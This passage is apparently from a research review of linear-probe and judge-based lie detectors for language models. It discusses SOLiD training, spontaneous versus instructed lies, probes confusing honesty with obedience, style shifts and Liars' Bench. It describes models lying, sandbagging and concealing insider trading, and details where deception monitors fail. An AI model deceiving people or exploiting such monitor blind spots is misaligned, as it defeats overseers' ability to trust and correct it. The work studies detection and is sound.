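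The partial versions of MASK also give the clearest evidence that similarity between datasets matters. One version included questions about facts in the model's instructions, like those in DolusChat. The other replaced these with cases in which the model repeats a falsehood after being challenged. Policies trained with detectors from the two versions told similar numbers of undetected lies, but the detector trained without the DolusChat-like questions had a consistently lower AUC and a much higher FPR. It also had fewer training examples (628 versus 784), though that difference seems too small to be the main reason.

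### How a policy can stay honest with a worse detector

A detector can get much worse without making the policy less honest, because false alarms in SOLiD add reviewing work but don't change the labels, which depend only on the TPR. Hollinsworth and colleagues compare detectors at the same TPR, so a worse detector has a lower threshold and sends more truthful responses for review.

A detector that raises too many false alarms is not worth using. With the worst Qwen detector in the table, the costly labeller reviews 79% of all responses to catch 90% of the lies, while reviewing a random 79% would catch 79% of the lies without any detector. With the DolusChat detector for Llama, the labeller catches the same 90% by reviewing 45% of responses. If lies were rarer than in DolusChat, the labeller would review even more false alarms for each lie caught.

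However, the comparison assumes that the developer knows the detector's TPR on the fine-tuning data. A developer who reuses a detector from another dataset presumably lacks the labelled lies to measure it, and would have to keep the original threshold and hope that it catches as many lies on the new data. If the true TPR were 30%, lies would win about 55% of comparisons and training would reward lying. The experiments therefore show that a transferred detector can produce honest policies at high cost if the developer sets its threshold correctly, but they don't show that a developer could do this without labelled lies.

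A few hundred carefully checked responses from the new task might be enough to set a rough threshold. A developer who can get those responses could also add them to the detector's training data, which might reduce the false alarms.

### The detectors also differed in scaling and regularization

Hollinsworth and colleagues varied the training data between detectors, but they also varied how they prepared the activations and limited the detectors' weights.

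The baseline detector was trained on standardized activations from off-policy DolusChat responses. Each activation vector contains thousands of numbers, and standardizing subtracts each number's average over the training examples, then divides by its spread. Cross-validation then chose the strength of the penalty on the detector's weights and its type, either L1, which pushes many weights to exactly zero, or L2, which shrinks them all.

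For all the other detectors, they divided every activation vector a by one number,

s = √((1/N) · Σ‖aₙ‖²)

where N is the number of training examples and ‖aₙ‖ is the length of the nth vector. They then applied an L2 penalty. This keeps the relative sizes of the numbers within each vector, which the researchers consider important when activations in the new data are larger or smaller than in the training data. Standardization can go wrong in that situation. If one number barely varies in the training data, dividing by its tiny spread magnifies it, and a modest change in the new data can then shift the score a lot.

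The scaling also changes how strongly the penalty acts. In a vector of 4,096 numbers, a typical number is about 1 after standardization but about 1/64 after division by s. The weights would then need to be 64 times as large to give the same score. Because an L2 penalty grows with the square of the weights, the same setting would penalize them about 4,000 times as much. Cross-validation could compensate by choosing a weaker penalty for the MASK detector trained on all five parts, but the researchers used one fixed setting for the on-policy, TrueFalseFacts and partial MASK detectors.

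The higher FPRs of the MASK and TrueFalseFacts detectors may be partly due to the scaling and the penalty. The comparison behind the "more than half" figure is cleaner, because the same off-policy detector had a low FPR on off-policy data and a high FPR on on-policy data. But this detector used standardization, the method the researchers avoided for transfer, so the other scaling method might have produced fewer false alarms. No reported comparison changes only the scaling.

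The difference may also affect the measured deception rates. The evaluation threshold is 0.999, and a strongly restrained detector rarely gives such extreme scores. In two examples from the 8B model, the reference model's truthful responses scored 0.31 and 0.55 with an on-policy detector, but 0.000 with the baseline detector. If lies score similarly far from 1, more of them would count as undetected even if the policies lie equally often. This would make the detectors with the newer scaling look worse, so it doesn't undermine the finding that policies trained with MASK detectors stayed about as honest.

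### Lies that nobody asked for

With the on-policy data, Hollinsworth and colleagues could also compare lies told under instruction with spontaneous lies, told without any added instruction. Spontaneous lies were rare in the test data, making up 271 of 2,979 lies (9%) from the 8B model and 122 of 2,928 (4%) from the 70B model. Another appendix gives the share of lies told without an instruction as 27–29%, which does not match these counts.

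Models may lie spontaneously only in certain situations, and the detector may give unusual scores to everything said in those situations. To allow for this, the researchers calculated the AUC within pairs, which is how often a lie scores above the truthful response to the same prompt.

| Model | Detector's training data | AUC within pairs, spontaneous lies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | On-policy | 0.61 |
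| Llama 8B | Off-policy | 0.54 |
| Llama 70B | On-policy | 0.72 |
| Llama 70B | Off-policy | 0.53 |

For instructed lies, the values were between 0.90 and 1.00. For spontaneous lies, the off-policy detectors did not do significantly better than chance, while the on-policy detectors found a weak signal. At the threshold used, the detector flagged only 9% of the 8B model's spontaneous lies (about 24) and 2% of the 70B model's (about 2).

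An overall TPR would not reveal this. A detector that caught every instructed lie from the 70B model but only 2% of the spontaneous ones would have a TPR of 96%. If all the lies in the preference data were like these spontaneous ones, the TPR would be far below the roughly 38% at which the labels start to favour honesty. Under the labelling formula, a lie would beat the truth in about 68% of comparisons at a TPR of 9%, and 72% at a TPR of 2%.

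Hollinsworth and colleagues do not see this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the lies it misses are subtle. Many rely on omission, euphemism, selective framing or invented details, and several disclose the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful response does. In one example, an assistant managing a hotel chain's food deliveries to refugee shelters is told in its instructions that recent deliveries contained only 60% of the promised supplies because of budget constraints. It reports this in the truthful response. In the deceptive one, it claims that the programme is meeting 82% of its commitments, then says that the last delivery was 40% short because of the budget. The detector scored the truthful response 0.20 and the deceptive one 0.16.

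That case is weak evidence against the detector. The 82% appears to be made up, but the response still discloses the shortfall. The truthful response also seems to make things up, since it partly blames a miscommunication with the vendor. If many of the pairs are like this, even a perfect detector of concealment would score close to chance.

The paper prints only four of the 393 spontaneous lies, though, so readers can't tell how many are this mild. People could label a sample without seeing the detector's scores, then check whether the detector also misses the clear lies. Missing only subtle lies would still be a problem in preference training, because training could then reward them. When Hollinsworth and colleagues checked their judge's labels, they found that the trained policy often relied on partial disclosures and changes of subject.

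The detectors may also have learned to recognize how models act when told to lie. Three of the paper's six examples of on-policy lies include stage directions, such as a nervous laugh, a hushed voice or a glance around the room. None of the four spontaneous lies describes the assistant's manner, though one opens with a note that a prompt appears on the screen. Length could be another clue, since the on-policy lies were on average about 50 tokens shorter than the truthful responses. A detector that relied on such clues would do very well on instructed lies but be of little use on others.

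Other research suggests that detectors trained on instructed lies can sometimes catch spontaneous ones. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, reports that probes trained on simple instructions or role-play had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.999 in more realistic scenarios, such as concealing insider trading. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* reports that, in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the best probe trained on instructed lies had an AUC of 0.918 on spontaneous ones, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous lies. A probe trained on spontaneous lies had an AUC of 0.999 on instructed ones.

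These figures are much higher than the 0.53 to 0.72 on DolusChat, possibly because the lies in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* were clearer. Its scenarios gave the model an incentive to fabricate or omit something specific. The AUCs there also compare responses to different prompts, so a probe could score higher by detecting differences between the situations as well as the lies. When probes trained on instructed lies in that study were also used to classify the type of lie, they correctly classified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions.

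A detector's success on instructed lies seems to be weak evidence that it will catch spontaneous ones, because the transfer ranges from very good to almost none depending on the test. FAR.AI's advice to match the detector's training data to the fine-tuning data is sensible, but matching who wrote the responses is not enough. The on-policy detectors met that condition but still missed most spontaneous lies, probably because their training data also consisted mainly of instructed ones.

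Training on spontaneous lies looks more promising, but such lies are slow to collect and hard to label. An honest model produces few of them, and a few hundred examples is a small training set for a detector with thousands of weights. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not train a detector mainly on spontaneous lies, so it is unknown whether such a detector would catch more spontaneous lies on DolusChat.

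## How the training prompts shape a detector

Some of the best-known lie detectors were trained on data that contains no lies. Each true statement appears twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest, and the detector learns to tell which instruction preceded it. This takes much less effort than collecting lies, but it makes the detector depend on the wording of two short prompts.

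### A probe trained on two instructions

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published the recipe in February 2025. According to von Klinski and colleagues, it follows an earlier probe by Zou and colleagues almost exactly, apart from replacing "untruthful" with "dishonest" in the instruction and using a different classifier. It has four steps:

1. Take a simple fact, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal.
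2. Feed it to the model as if the model had written it, after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world. Then do the same with a dishonest person.
3. Save the activations for every token of the statement except the last five.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts which instruction the model received.

Cutting off the last five tokens keeps the probe from learning whether the statement is true. After "The blue whale is the", the statement could still turn out true or false, so any difference in the activations must come from the instruction.

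Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe on responses that Llama 3.3 70B wrote itself, in scenarios that included sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test of its abilities). The probe's AUCs of at least 0.96 are impressive given that it was trained only on simple facts, but its detection rate at a 1% FPR is less impressive, at 73.2% after Cooney and colleagues' correction.

Detection rates can be even lower despite a high AUC. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a different probe, which detects falsification by AI agents and has an AUC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs when false alarms were limited to 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when the limit was 1%.

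Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledge that their probes can respond to the topic of deception instead of deception itself. The probe sometimes flagged completely honest responses, and averaging its scores over a whole response caused further errors.

### Earlier false alarms on fiction and code

Similar problems had come up in 2024, when a researcher used Zou and colleagues' recipe to build a detector for Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, and tried it on ordinary chatbot requests. The detector easily distinguished lies the model was asked to tell from facts it was asked to state. It also flagged answers the model made up to questions about things that don't exist, which could be useful.

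But the detector flagged fiction as well, along with correct answers to coding and reasoning questions. Trivial changes to a prompt could change its response. It responded much less strongly to a program that printed "hello world" ten times than to one that printed a less common phrase, and it flagged a subtraction problem about dollars when an invented currency replaced the dollars. It also tended to flag the answer "no", even when the question was whether the model liked dogs.

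The researcher suggested that the detector might be detecting anything other than factual recall. That would not be surprising, because its honest training examples were all facts and included no stories or code.

The remedy was to add pairs of fiction and lies to the training data, with the fiction labelled honest. The original method, which looks for the main direction in which paired activations differ, could then no longer separate facts from lies. Logistic regression could, and the detector trained with it stopped flagging fiction but still flagged correct code and reasoning. The same procedure applied to Microsoft's Phi-3 produced few false alarms, but the detector also missed the invented answers.

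### Which choices matter most

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, researchers from LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute measured how much each choice in building a probe affects the result. They trained 2,000 probes on Google's Gemma 2 9B using different combinations of four choices, then repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Choice | What the researchers varied | Share of variance in AUC, Gemma | Share, Llama |
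|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | Wording and kind of deception | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | Layers 20, 25 and 31 in Gemma | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training facts | One existing dataset and 11 new ones | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | Five selections, such as the first 5 or all but the last 10 | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Unexplained | | 23.6% | 18.4% |

The researchers used an analysis of variance. For each choice, it computes

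share = Σ nₖ(mₖ − m)² / Σ (Aᵢ − m)²

where Aᵢ is the AUC of probe i, m is the average over all probes, and mₖ is the average over the nₖ probes that use option k. Suppose one instruction pair gives AUCs of 0.80 and 0.82 at two layers, and another gives 0.60 and 0.62. The instructions then account for 99% of the variance and the layer for 1%. If the second pair had given 0.79 and 0.81, the instructions would account for only 20% and the layer for 80%, even though changing the layer still moves the AUC by the same 0.02.

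Each choice's share of the variance therefore depends on which options the researchers tried. They wrote a very varied set of instructions with the help of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic. The set had 23 pairs for specific behaviours and 34 that expressed honesty and dishonesty in different ways, from "Always tell the truth" to long descriptions of an assistant's character. Seven of the 23 were controls about behaviour that isn't deceptive, such as joking or role-play. Probes trained on those would probably do badly, which would have raised the share for instructions if the analysis included them. The researchers tried a much narrower range of layers. A developer who compared very early layers with middle ones might find that the layer matters a lot.

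The paper is also unclear about which test data the analysis used. The text refers to the validation set, which came from three datasets, but a caption refers to the evaluation datasets. In either case, the 70.6% figure describes how much the probes differed on fixed data, not the share of a detector's mistakes that come from its prompts.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* supports the finding that wording matters with a different kind of experiment, a game in which Llama-3.1-8B knows a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. The probe is trained to read the true bit from conversations with allies. When it was refitted under each of 14 versions of the system prompt, its AUC on conversations with rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe fitted under one reference prompt had an AUC of at least 0.875 on all 14.

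Under one version, the refitted probe and the reference probe were both 100% accurate on held-out conversations with allies. With rivals, their AUCs were 0.080 and 0.986, respectively. A developer who checked the probes only on honest conversations could not have known which one to use.

### One universal probe or many targeted ones

A developer could look for the best pair of instructions overall or use a different pair for each kind of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* compares these options on ten datasets of responses from Gemma. For the second option, the researchers took 16 kinds of deception from a 1991 taxonomy, including white lies, bluffs, evasion and forgery. The pair for concealment, for example, contrasts being transparent about the basis for a claim with hiding it.

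The default instructions gave an average AUC of 0.689, far below the results Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported. On sandbagging, one of the scenarios where the original probe did well, the AUC was 0.518, about the same as guessing. The model here was smaller than theirs and its responses were different, so a good result with this recipe on one model seems to be weak evidence that it will work on another.

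The best single probe raised the average by 0.032, to 0.721. Choosing the best targeted probe separately for each dataset raised it by 0.108, to 0.797. The paper gives these results for individual datasets:

| Dataset | Default probe | Best targeted probe | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game (persuading a user of a false claim) | 0.984 | 0.985 | 0.001 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 | 0.059 |
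| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 | 0.139 |
| MASK, doubling down on a lie | 0.565 | 0.727 | 0.162 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 | 0.323 |

The 0.108 is an upper bound because the researchers ran all the targeted probes on each dataset and reported the one whose scores best matched the correct labels. A developer choosing from the same probes without labels can at best do as well as that.

Some of the gain is probably luck. The smallest dataset, AI Liar, has only 54 responses, so if a probe's true AUC is 0.7, its measured AUC will typically be off by about 0.07. The best of 16 equally good, unrelated probes would then have a measured AUC above 0.8. Luck matters less in the actual comparison because most datasets are larger and many of the probes give similar scores.

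Another, simpler explanation for the largest gain is that the default probe scored below chance on that dataset, with an AUC of 0.374. Anyone with access to the labels could have reversed its scores to get 0.626. Compared with that reversed probe, the targeted probe gains only 0.071 on the dataset, and the average gain over all ten datasets falls from 0.108 to about 0.08.

The 0.032 isn't a limit on what a universal probe could do. The researchers chose that probe using 50 responses from each of three datasets, none of them from MASK, where the default probe had the most room to improve. One of the three was AI Liar, which has a listed size of 54. Unless that figure excludes the 50 responses used for selection, only four were left for testing. A more varied validation set might have led to a better choice.

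The 0.108 limit also applies only to these 16 instruction pairs. Probes trained on part of each evaluation dataset and tested on the rest reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. These probes can use quirks of the dataset, so 0.993 is not a realistic target for new situations, but the activations clearly hold more usable information than the instruction pairs extract.

### What happens when the kind of deception is known

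The researchers ran two further tests to see whether a developer could get some of this gain in advance. In the first, they split each dataset in half at random, found the best targeted probe on one half, and checked its rank on the other. It ranked first in 45% of cases, compared with 6% by chance, and in the top three in 67%. For responses written under an instruction to deceive, the same probe ranked first every time. For doubling down on a lie, which had the second-largest gain in the table, probe rankings on the two halves were only weakly correlated (0.20). This test still requires labelled lies from the right dataset, and the paper reports only ranks for it, not how much of the AUC gain remains.

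The second test used synthetic data. For each of the 16 kinds of deception, the researchers instructed a model to engage in it or avoid it, using different wording from the training prompts. The matching probe beat the default one in 12 of the 16 cases. It ranked among the top three probes in eight cases, compared with about three cases expected by chance. The matching probes had AUCs of 0.999 for evasion, 0.993 for hoaxes and 0.989 for forgery.

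So knowing the kind of deception helps somewhat, but the paper's claim that the test confirms the ceiling can be reached in advance seems too strong. Half of the matching probes did not make the top three. Many different probes did well on evasion, hoaxes and forgery, which the paper cites as evidence of a signal common to several kinds of deception. The probes' scores also fell into only a few clusters. The probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies were nearly interchangeable, with an average correlation of 0.85. The synthetic lies were all instructed, so the result may not carry over to spontaneous ones.

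The paper recommends that organizations choose probes to match the kinds of deception that worry them most. This is reasonable, but the targeted probes would not be ready for use as monitors. If the scores for lies and for honest statements follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.797 catches only about 12% of lies at a false positive rate of 1%. The paper says matched probes substantially reduce false positives, but it supports this only with AUCs.

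### Do instruction pairs capture intent?

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* claims that instruction pairs capture "deceptive intent rather than content-specific patterns". Its argument is that changing the instructions, and therefore the intent, affected the probes a lot, while changing the facts had little effect. The recipe also hides the end of each statement, so the probe can't learn from whether the statement is true.

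The facts have little effect partly because each one appears once with each instruction, so its subject can't help predict the label and largely cancels out. The small effect shows that the pairing works, but not that what remains is intent, because the two instructions also differ in their wording, in the character the model should play and in what counts as obeying.

An instruction to lie is also different from a lie. If the two instructions are equally common, the label "the instruction was dishonest" agrees with the label "the model lied" at a rate of

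½ · [(1 − d_honest) + d_dishonest]

where d is the share of responses in which the model lies under each instruction, as *The Truth Was Never Gone* points out. If a model lies in 5% of responses when told to be honest and in 60% when told to be dishonest, the labels agree 77.5% of the time. If the rates are 0% and 100%, the labels agree perfectly, and the data can't show which one the probe has learned.

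In the game with allies and rivals, such probes did not consistently detect when the model actually lied. Only two of the five tests had enough examples to judge, and their AUCs were 0.607 and 0.080. In another check, the probes could still distinguish which instruction came before an inserted response, even though none of these responses mentioned the secret bit and so none could be a lie about it.

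If the probes detected intent to deceive, they should ignore falsehoods that are not meant to fool anyone. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested this on two probes trained by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues: the instruction-pair probe and one trained on short scenes in which a character has a reason to lie. Both wrongly flagged 87–100% of responses when the model was being sarcastic, playing a game of "wrong answers only", or reciting a line as an actor in rehearsal.

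Other results from the same test fit the intent reading better. Both probes flagged fewer than 36% of responses in which the model paraphrased or translated someone else's lie. When the model spoke as a medieval peasant who sincerely holds false beliefs, the instruction-pair probe flagged 4% of responses and the role-play probe flagged 96%. The instruction-pair probe therefore doesn't react to every falsehood, and it seems to react to a mixture of things, including some kinds of playful or theatrical language. Gupta and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other probes or models.

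One of the examples in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* is also hard to reconcile with its claim. The model plays a Boeing spokesperson whose instructions allow it to omit or downplay information, and an airline executive asks whether the company knew about software problems before two crashes. The default probe flagged the model's truthful answer as deceptive, but the probe trained on instructions about overt lies did not. The researchers suggest that the default probe may respond to the model departing from its role, and that the better probe may respond to whether the answer is factually correct. If so, the better probe succeeds because it responds to content.

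### Separating honesty from obedience

The Boeing example suggests that a probe can learn to recognize obedience instead of honesty, because a model trained to be honest is usually following its instructions when it tells the truth. Von Klinski and colleagues tested for this on Llama 3.3 70B. In one test, the model had to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. They compared the activations for a correct answer in the wrong type of brackets with those for a wrong answer in square brackets.

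They also tested the probes on personas such as a flat-earther. At first, the false answers followed the persona's prompt and the true answers followed an ordinary assistant prompt, so a probe could get the right result from the prompt alone. The researchers then placed both answers after the persona's prompt. These are the AUCs:

| Probe's training data | Personas, different prompts | Personas, same prompt | Correct answer breaks the format |
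|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Honest and untruthful instructions (Zou) | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| DolusChat (Cundy and Gleave) | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts, some with an instruction to answer wrongly (von Klinski) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first probe rated the wrong answer to the sums as more honest in 83% of comparisons, although nobody is pretending there. One could defend its 0.438 by saying that a flat-earther who calls the earth round is being insincere, but that defence doesn't apply to the sums.

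The DolusChat detector did well on the personas, probably because the label can't be inferred from the prompts in its paired training data. But it did worst of all on the sums. The SOLiD experiments did not test for this weakness. A detector that confuses honesty with obedience could be unreliable when a user or company asks the model to mislead someone.

To train their own probe, von Klinski and colleagues added questions on which the system prompt tells the model to give the wrong answer. They supplied both a true and a false answer and labelled each accordingly, so the obedient answer was always labelled false. The perfect score on the sums is therefore unsurprising. The result on personas is better evidence, with an AUC of at least 0.900 on each of three models.

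This also qualifies the finding that training data hardly matters. The 2.5% in the analysis of variance came from changing the subject and structure of the facts, while the training data for this probe changed how truth relates to the instructions.

Adding examples of deception can have a similar effect. *The Truth Was Never Gone* describes a model trained to deceive rivals every time in the game with the secret bit. A probe fitted only on conversations with allies had an AUC of 0.006 at the final layer, and one fitted on conversations with both allies and rivals had an AUC of 1.000. The second probe had about twice as many examples, and it needed labelled examples of the deception, which a developer may not have. The task was also easier than detecting most lies, because the prompt stated the secret bit.

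Removing the known confusions may not be enough to make a detector reliable. On Google's Gemma 4 31B, a probe by Cooney and colleagues that reads the model's answer to "Did you lie?" scored almost perfectly on the test with the sums and on two other tests for known confusions. But when true and false answers followed the same persona prompt, its AUC was 0.171, well below the 0.5 expected by chance.

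## Changes of writing style and kinds of lie

A developer who trains a detector on one set of lies will probably use it on models that write in other styles and lie for other reasons. Training on more varied data made probes on Google's Gemma 3 models almost unaffected by unfamiliar styles, although the experiment does not show that narrow data caused their original failure. More varied data has had mixed results for unfamiliar kinds of lie, and both standard probes and judges that read the text fail on one kind.

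### Eight changes of style

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once when instructed to be honest and once when instructed to give a false answer. The probe read the activations at the last token of the response. Its AUC on held-out questions was at least 0.998 at every model size.

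Kumar then added a style to both instructions, so that the model had to answer honestly, or deliberately falsely, in the manner of a pirate or a robot. There were 200 honest and 200 deceptive responses in each of eight styles, and the probes were the same as before. These are the AUCs for four of the styles and the average of all eight:

| Style | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
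| Pirate | 0.499 | 0.862 | 0.672 | 0.544 |
| Formal academic | 0.820 | 0.771 | 0.638 | 0.482 |
| Robotic | 0.618 | 0.542 | 0.579 | 0.429 |
| Sarcastic | 0.547 | 0.747 | 0.566 | 0.489 |
| Average of all eight | 0.652 | 0.759 | 0.609 | 0.485 |

On the largest model, a one-sentence request for a different style reduced a probe's accuracy from nearly perfect to chance. In Kumar's explanation, honest and deceptive answers differ slightly in style even under neutral prompts, and the probe learns those differences. A style instruction overwrites them, and larger models follow such instructions more faithfully.

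The smallest model doesn't fit this explanation well. Kumar says it follows style instructions poorly, so its probe should have been the most robust, but its average AUC was about 0.11 lower than the 4B model's.

### Four ideas about how models represent deception

The failure could also come from the way models represent deception, in which case better training data might not help. Kumar tested four hypotheses, with predictions fixed in advance:

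| Hypothesis | Main prediction | Result | Kumar's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception is one direction in the activations | A probe trained on one dataset has an AUC of at least 0.90 on the others | AUCs as low as 0.147 | Rejected |
| Deception is a subspace spanned by a few directions | Several directions stand out from chance, and using several beats using one | Using several was better, but none stood out | Weakly supported |
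| Deception is a cone, in which the opposite of a deceptive direction is not itself deceptive | The directions are lopsided | Not testable without a clear subspace | Inconclusive |
| Probes detect the model's uncertainty about its next token | Probe scores and uncertainty have a correlation above 0.8 | Correlation of at most 0.454 | Rejected |

The evidence is clearest against the uncertainty hypothesis. Kumar removed everything in the activations that correlated with uncertainty, and the AUC fell by at most 0.004 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

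Some of the evidence against a single direction is weak. Kumar reduced the activations to their principal components, the axes along which they vary most. A probe that used only the first component had an AUC of 0.61 to 0.80, while one that used five reached 0.91 to 0.99. But the ordinary probe also uses a single direction, w, and its AUC was at least 0.998. The comparison therefore shows only that the axis of greatest variation is not the one that best separates lies from truth. The probes' failures between datasets are better evidence, because the direction that works for one kind of lie does not work for another.

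Kumar tested for a subspace by comparing the differences between honest and deceptive activations with copies that had randomly flipped signs. If the flips applied to whole vectors, the test could hardly have found a subspace even if one existed, because reversing a vector does not change how far it extends along any axis.

### Training on several styles

Narrow training data was still a possible explanation. To test it, Kumar trained new probes for the 4B and 27B models on neutral text plus the pirate, formal, robotic and poetic styles. On the other four styles (Shakespearean, childlike, slang and sarcastic), the new probes had average AUCs of 0.979 and 0.983. Sarcasm remained the hardest, at 0.937 and 0.932.

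Kumar concludes that the worsening with size is "entirely a training-distribution artifact". The results for the same four styles in the two experiments suggest otherwise. The first row of this table is calculated from Kumar's figures for each style:

| Average AUC on the four unseen styles | 4B | 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral training text, first experiment | 0.778 | 0.485 |
| Neutral training text, second experiment | 0.916 | 0.921 |
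| Neutral text and four other styles, second experiment | 0.979 | 0.983 |

In the second experiment, the probe trained only on neutral text already did well. In the 27B model, its AUC was 0.436 higher than in the first experiment, and adding other styles to the training data raised it by another 0.062. Kumar attributes the larger gain to using layer 34 instead of layer 27. He does not explain the similar change in the 4B model, where the AUC for the robotic style rose from 0.542 to 0.993 without any style training.

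The experiment supports part of the claim. A simple linear probe can detect the signal in a large model whatever the style, so the architecture does not make detection impossible. Training on varied data also removed about three quarters of the remaining ranking errors, though the new probes also had more training examples. The experiment does not show that narrow data caused the collapse at 27B, since a probe trained on equally narrow data at another layer mostly avoided it. Results on neutral text gave Kumar little basis for choosing the layer, because the AUC was above 0.996 at every layer past the first 30%.

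The second experiment also shows no worsening with model size before any styles are added. In other research, detectors improved somewhat with size on DolusChat. Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on instructed lies from 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and all four did better on more capable models. The rank correlation between model capability and detector accuracy ranged from 0.41 to 0.71.

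It is also unclear whether Kumar's probes detect lies. In 29–41% of the supposedly deceptive responses, the model gave the correct answer despite the instruction to lie. The probes scored these failed lies the same as successful ones, with AUCs of 0.998 to 1.000 for both. The split between failed and successful lies is itself rough because it depends on matching text. One answer that correctly named World War II was counted as a lie because the text check required "WWII".

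The styled prompts kept the same request to answer honestly or falsely, so a probe that only detects that request would also pass the style test. Kumar thinks the evidence favours this explanation. Such a probe might still help detect when a model has been told to deceive, but it would not show whether the model had complied.

### From new styles to new kinds of lie

A change in the kind of lie can be much harder for probes to handle, as results on Kumar's other datasets show. One contains role-played deception, and another contains answers that contradict the model's estimated belief. On the 27B model, the probe trained on factual lies had an AUC of 0.460 on role-play and 0.147 on contradicted beliefs. The role-play probe transferred well on the 4B model, with AUCs of 0.874 and 0.854 on the other two datasets, but the second fell to 0.222 on the 27B model.

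Kumar says that kinds of deception become more distinct as models grow. The average over all six transfers was slightly higher at 12B (0.58) than at 1B (0.53), and fell only at 27B (0.42). The paper also gives an average of 0.60 for what it describes as the same test at 27B. Transfer is poor on either figure, but the claimed trend is doubtful. Kumar did not report whether training on several styles improved transfer between these datasets.

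### The lies in Liars' Bench

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) tests lie detectors on different kinds of lie. It contains 72,863 honest and dishonest responses from Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B and Gemma-3-27B. Its seven datasets differ in why the model lies and what the lie is about, such as the world or the model itself.

The benchmark's Mean Probe learns from pairs of honest and dishonest instructions. *The Geometry of Lies* reports its AUCs for Llama:

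| Kind of lie | What the model does | Models | Mean Probe's AUC, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | Tries to convince the user of a false claim about itself | Llama, Gemma | 1.00 |
| Instructed deception | Misjudges a statement because its instructions tell it to deceive | All four | 0.95 |
| Insider trading | Conceals that it traded on inside information | Llama, Mistral, Gemma | 0.93 |
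| Gender secret | Denies knowing the user's gender, after training to know and hide it | Llama, Mistral | 0.45 |
| Harm-pressure choice | Picks a wrong answer to a hazardous question that it can answer correctly | Llama, Qwen, Mistral | 0.41 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | Denies knowing the answer to such a question | Llama, Qwen, Mistral | 0.12 |
| Soft trigger | Answers wrongly after a trigger phrase, because of special training | All four | Not reported there |

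According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Kretschmar and colleagues left Gemma out of the two harm-pressure sets because it produced fewer than 100 lies. They left Mistral and Qwen out of the convincing game because their self-descriptions were inconsistent under neutral conditions. *Telling FIBS* explains that the trigger in the last dataset can be a man's first name, an afternoon or evening time, or a formal greeting.

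The Mean Probe does well when the prompt asks for or encourages a lie and badly when the lie comes from the model's own caution or from special training. Its poor score on harm-pressure choices may be partly due to bad labels. When Cooney and colleagues used another model to check the answer key for Llama's responses, its labels differed from the key for 34% of the responses labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. The result for the gender secret is also uncertain, because the model trained to believe that its user is male assumed so in only 49% of new situations where gender mattered.

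### When a lie and the truth are the same sentence

The knowledge reports give the clearest example of lies that detectors miss. Of Llama's 139 lies in this dataset, 125 are denials of knowledge, many of them identical to honest denials. For example, "I do not know the answer." appears 78 times as a lie and 112 times as the truth. The language model that Kretschmar and colleagues tested as a judge was the strongest detector overall, but it could not detect these lies because nothing in the text shows what the model being judged knows.

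A detector can still get a high score on this dataset without telling true denials from false ones. The model denies knowing the answer in only 135 of the 2,000 honest responses and says it knows in the rest. Flagging every denial catches 90% of the lies and wrongly flags 7% of the honest responses, for an AUC of 0.916. Scoring every denial as honest would give 0.084. The Mean Probe's 0.12 is close to that, so the probe may simply be treating denials as a sign of honesty.

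The benchmark includes two other probes. The Follow-Up Probe reads the activations after the researchers ask whether the last response was deceptive and supply the answer "No". Its AUC on Llama's knowledge reports was 0.14. The Upper-Bound Probe, which is trained on examples from the benchmark itself, reached 0.97, only slightly better than flagging every denial.

A detector can rank lies above honest responses well and still flag no lies. *The Geometry of Lies* trained a probe in the same way as the Mean Probe, but at the middle layer. This probe had an AUC of 0.936 on the knowledge reports, but it flagged none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold, which flags 1% of responses to ordinary requests.

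Judges have trouble with other lies too. Cooney and colleagues used GPT-5.5 Pro as a judge, showing it each model's answer and any written reasoning but not the instruction to lie. The judge's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest responses, was 0.98 for several reasoning models but only 0.53 for Llama-3.3-70B, which does not write out its reasoning before answering. Without that reasoning, a judge has little to distinguish a lie about a trivia question from an honest mistake.

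### Lie type, depth and sparsity

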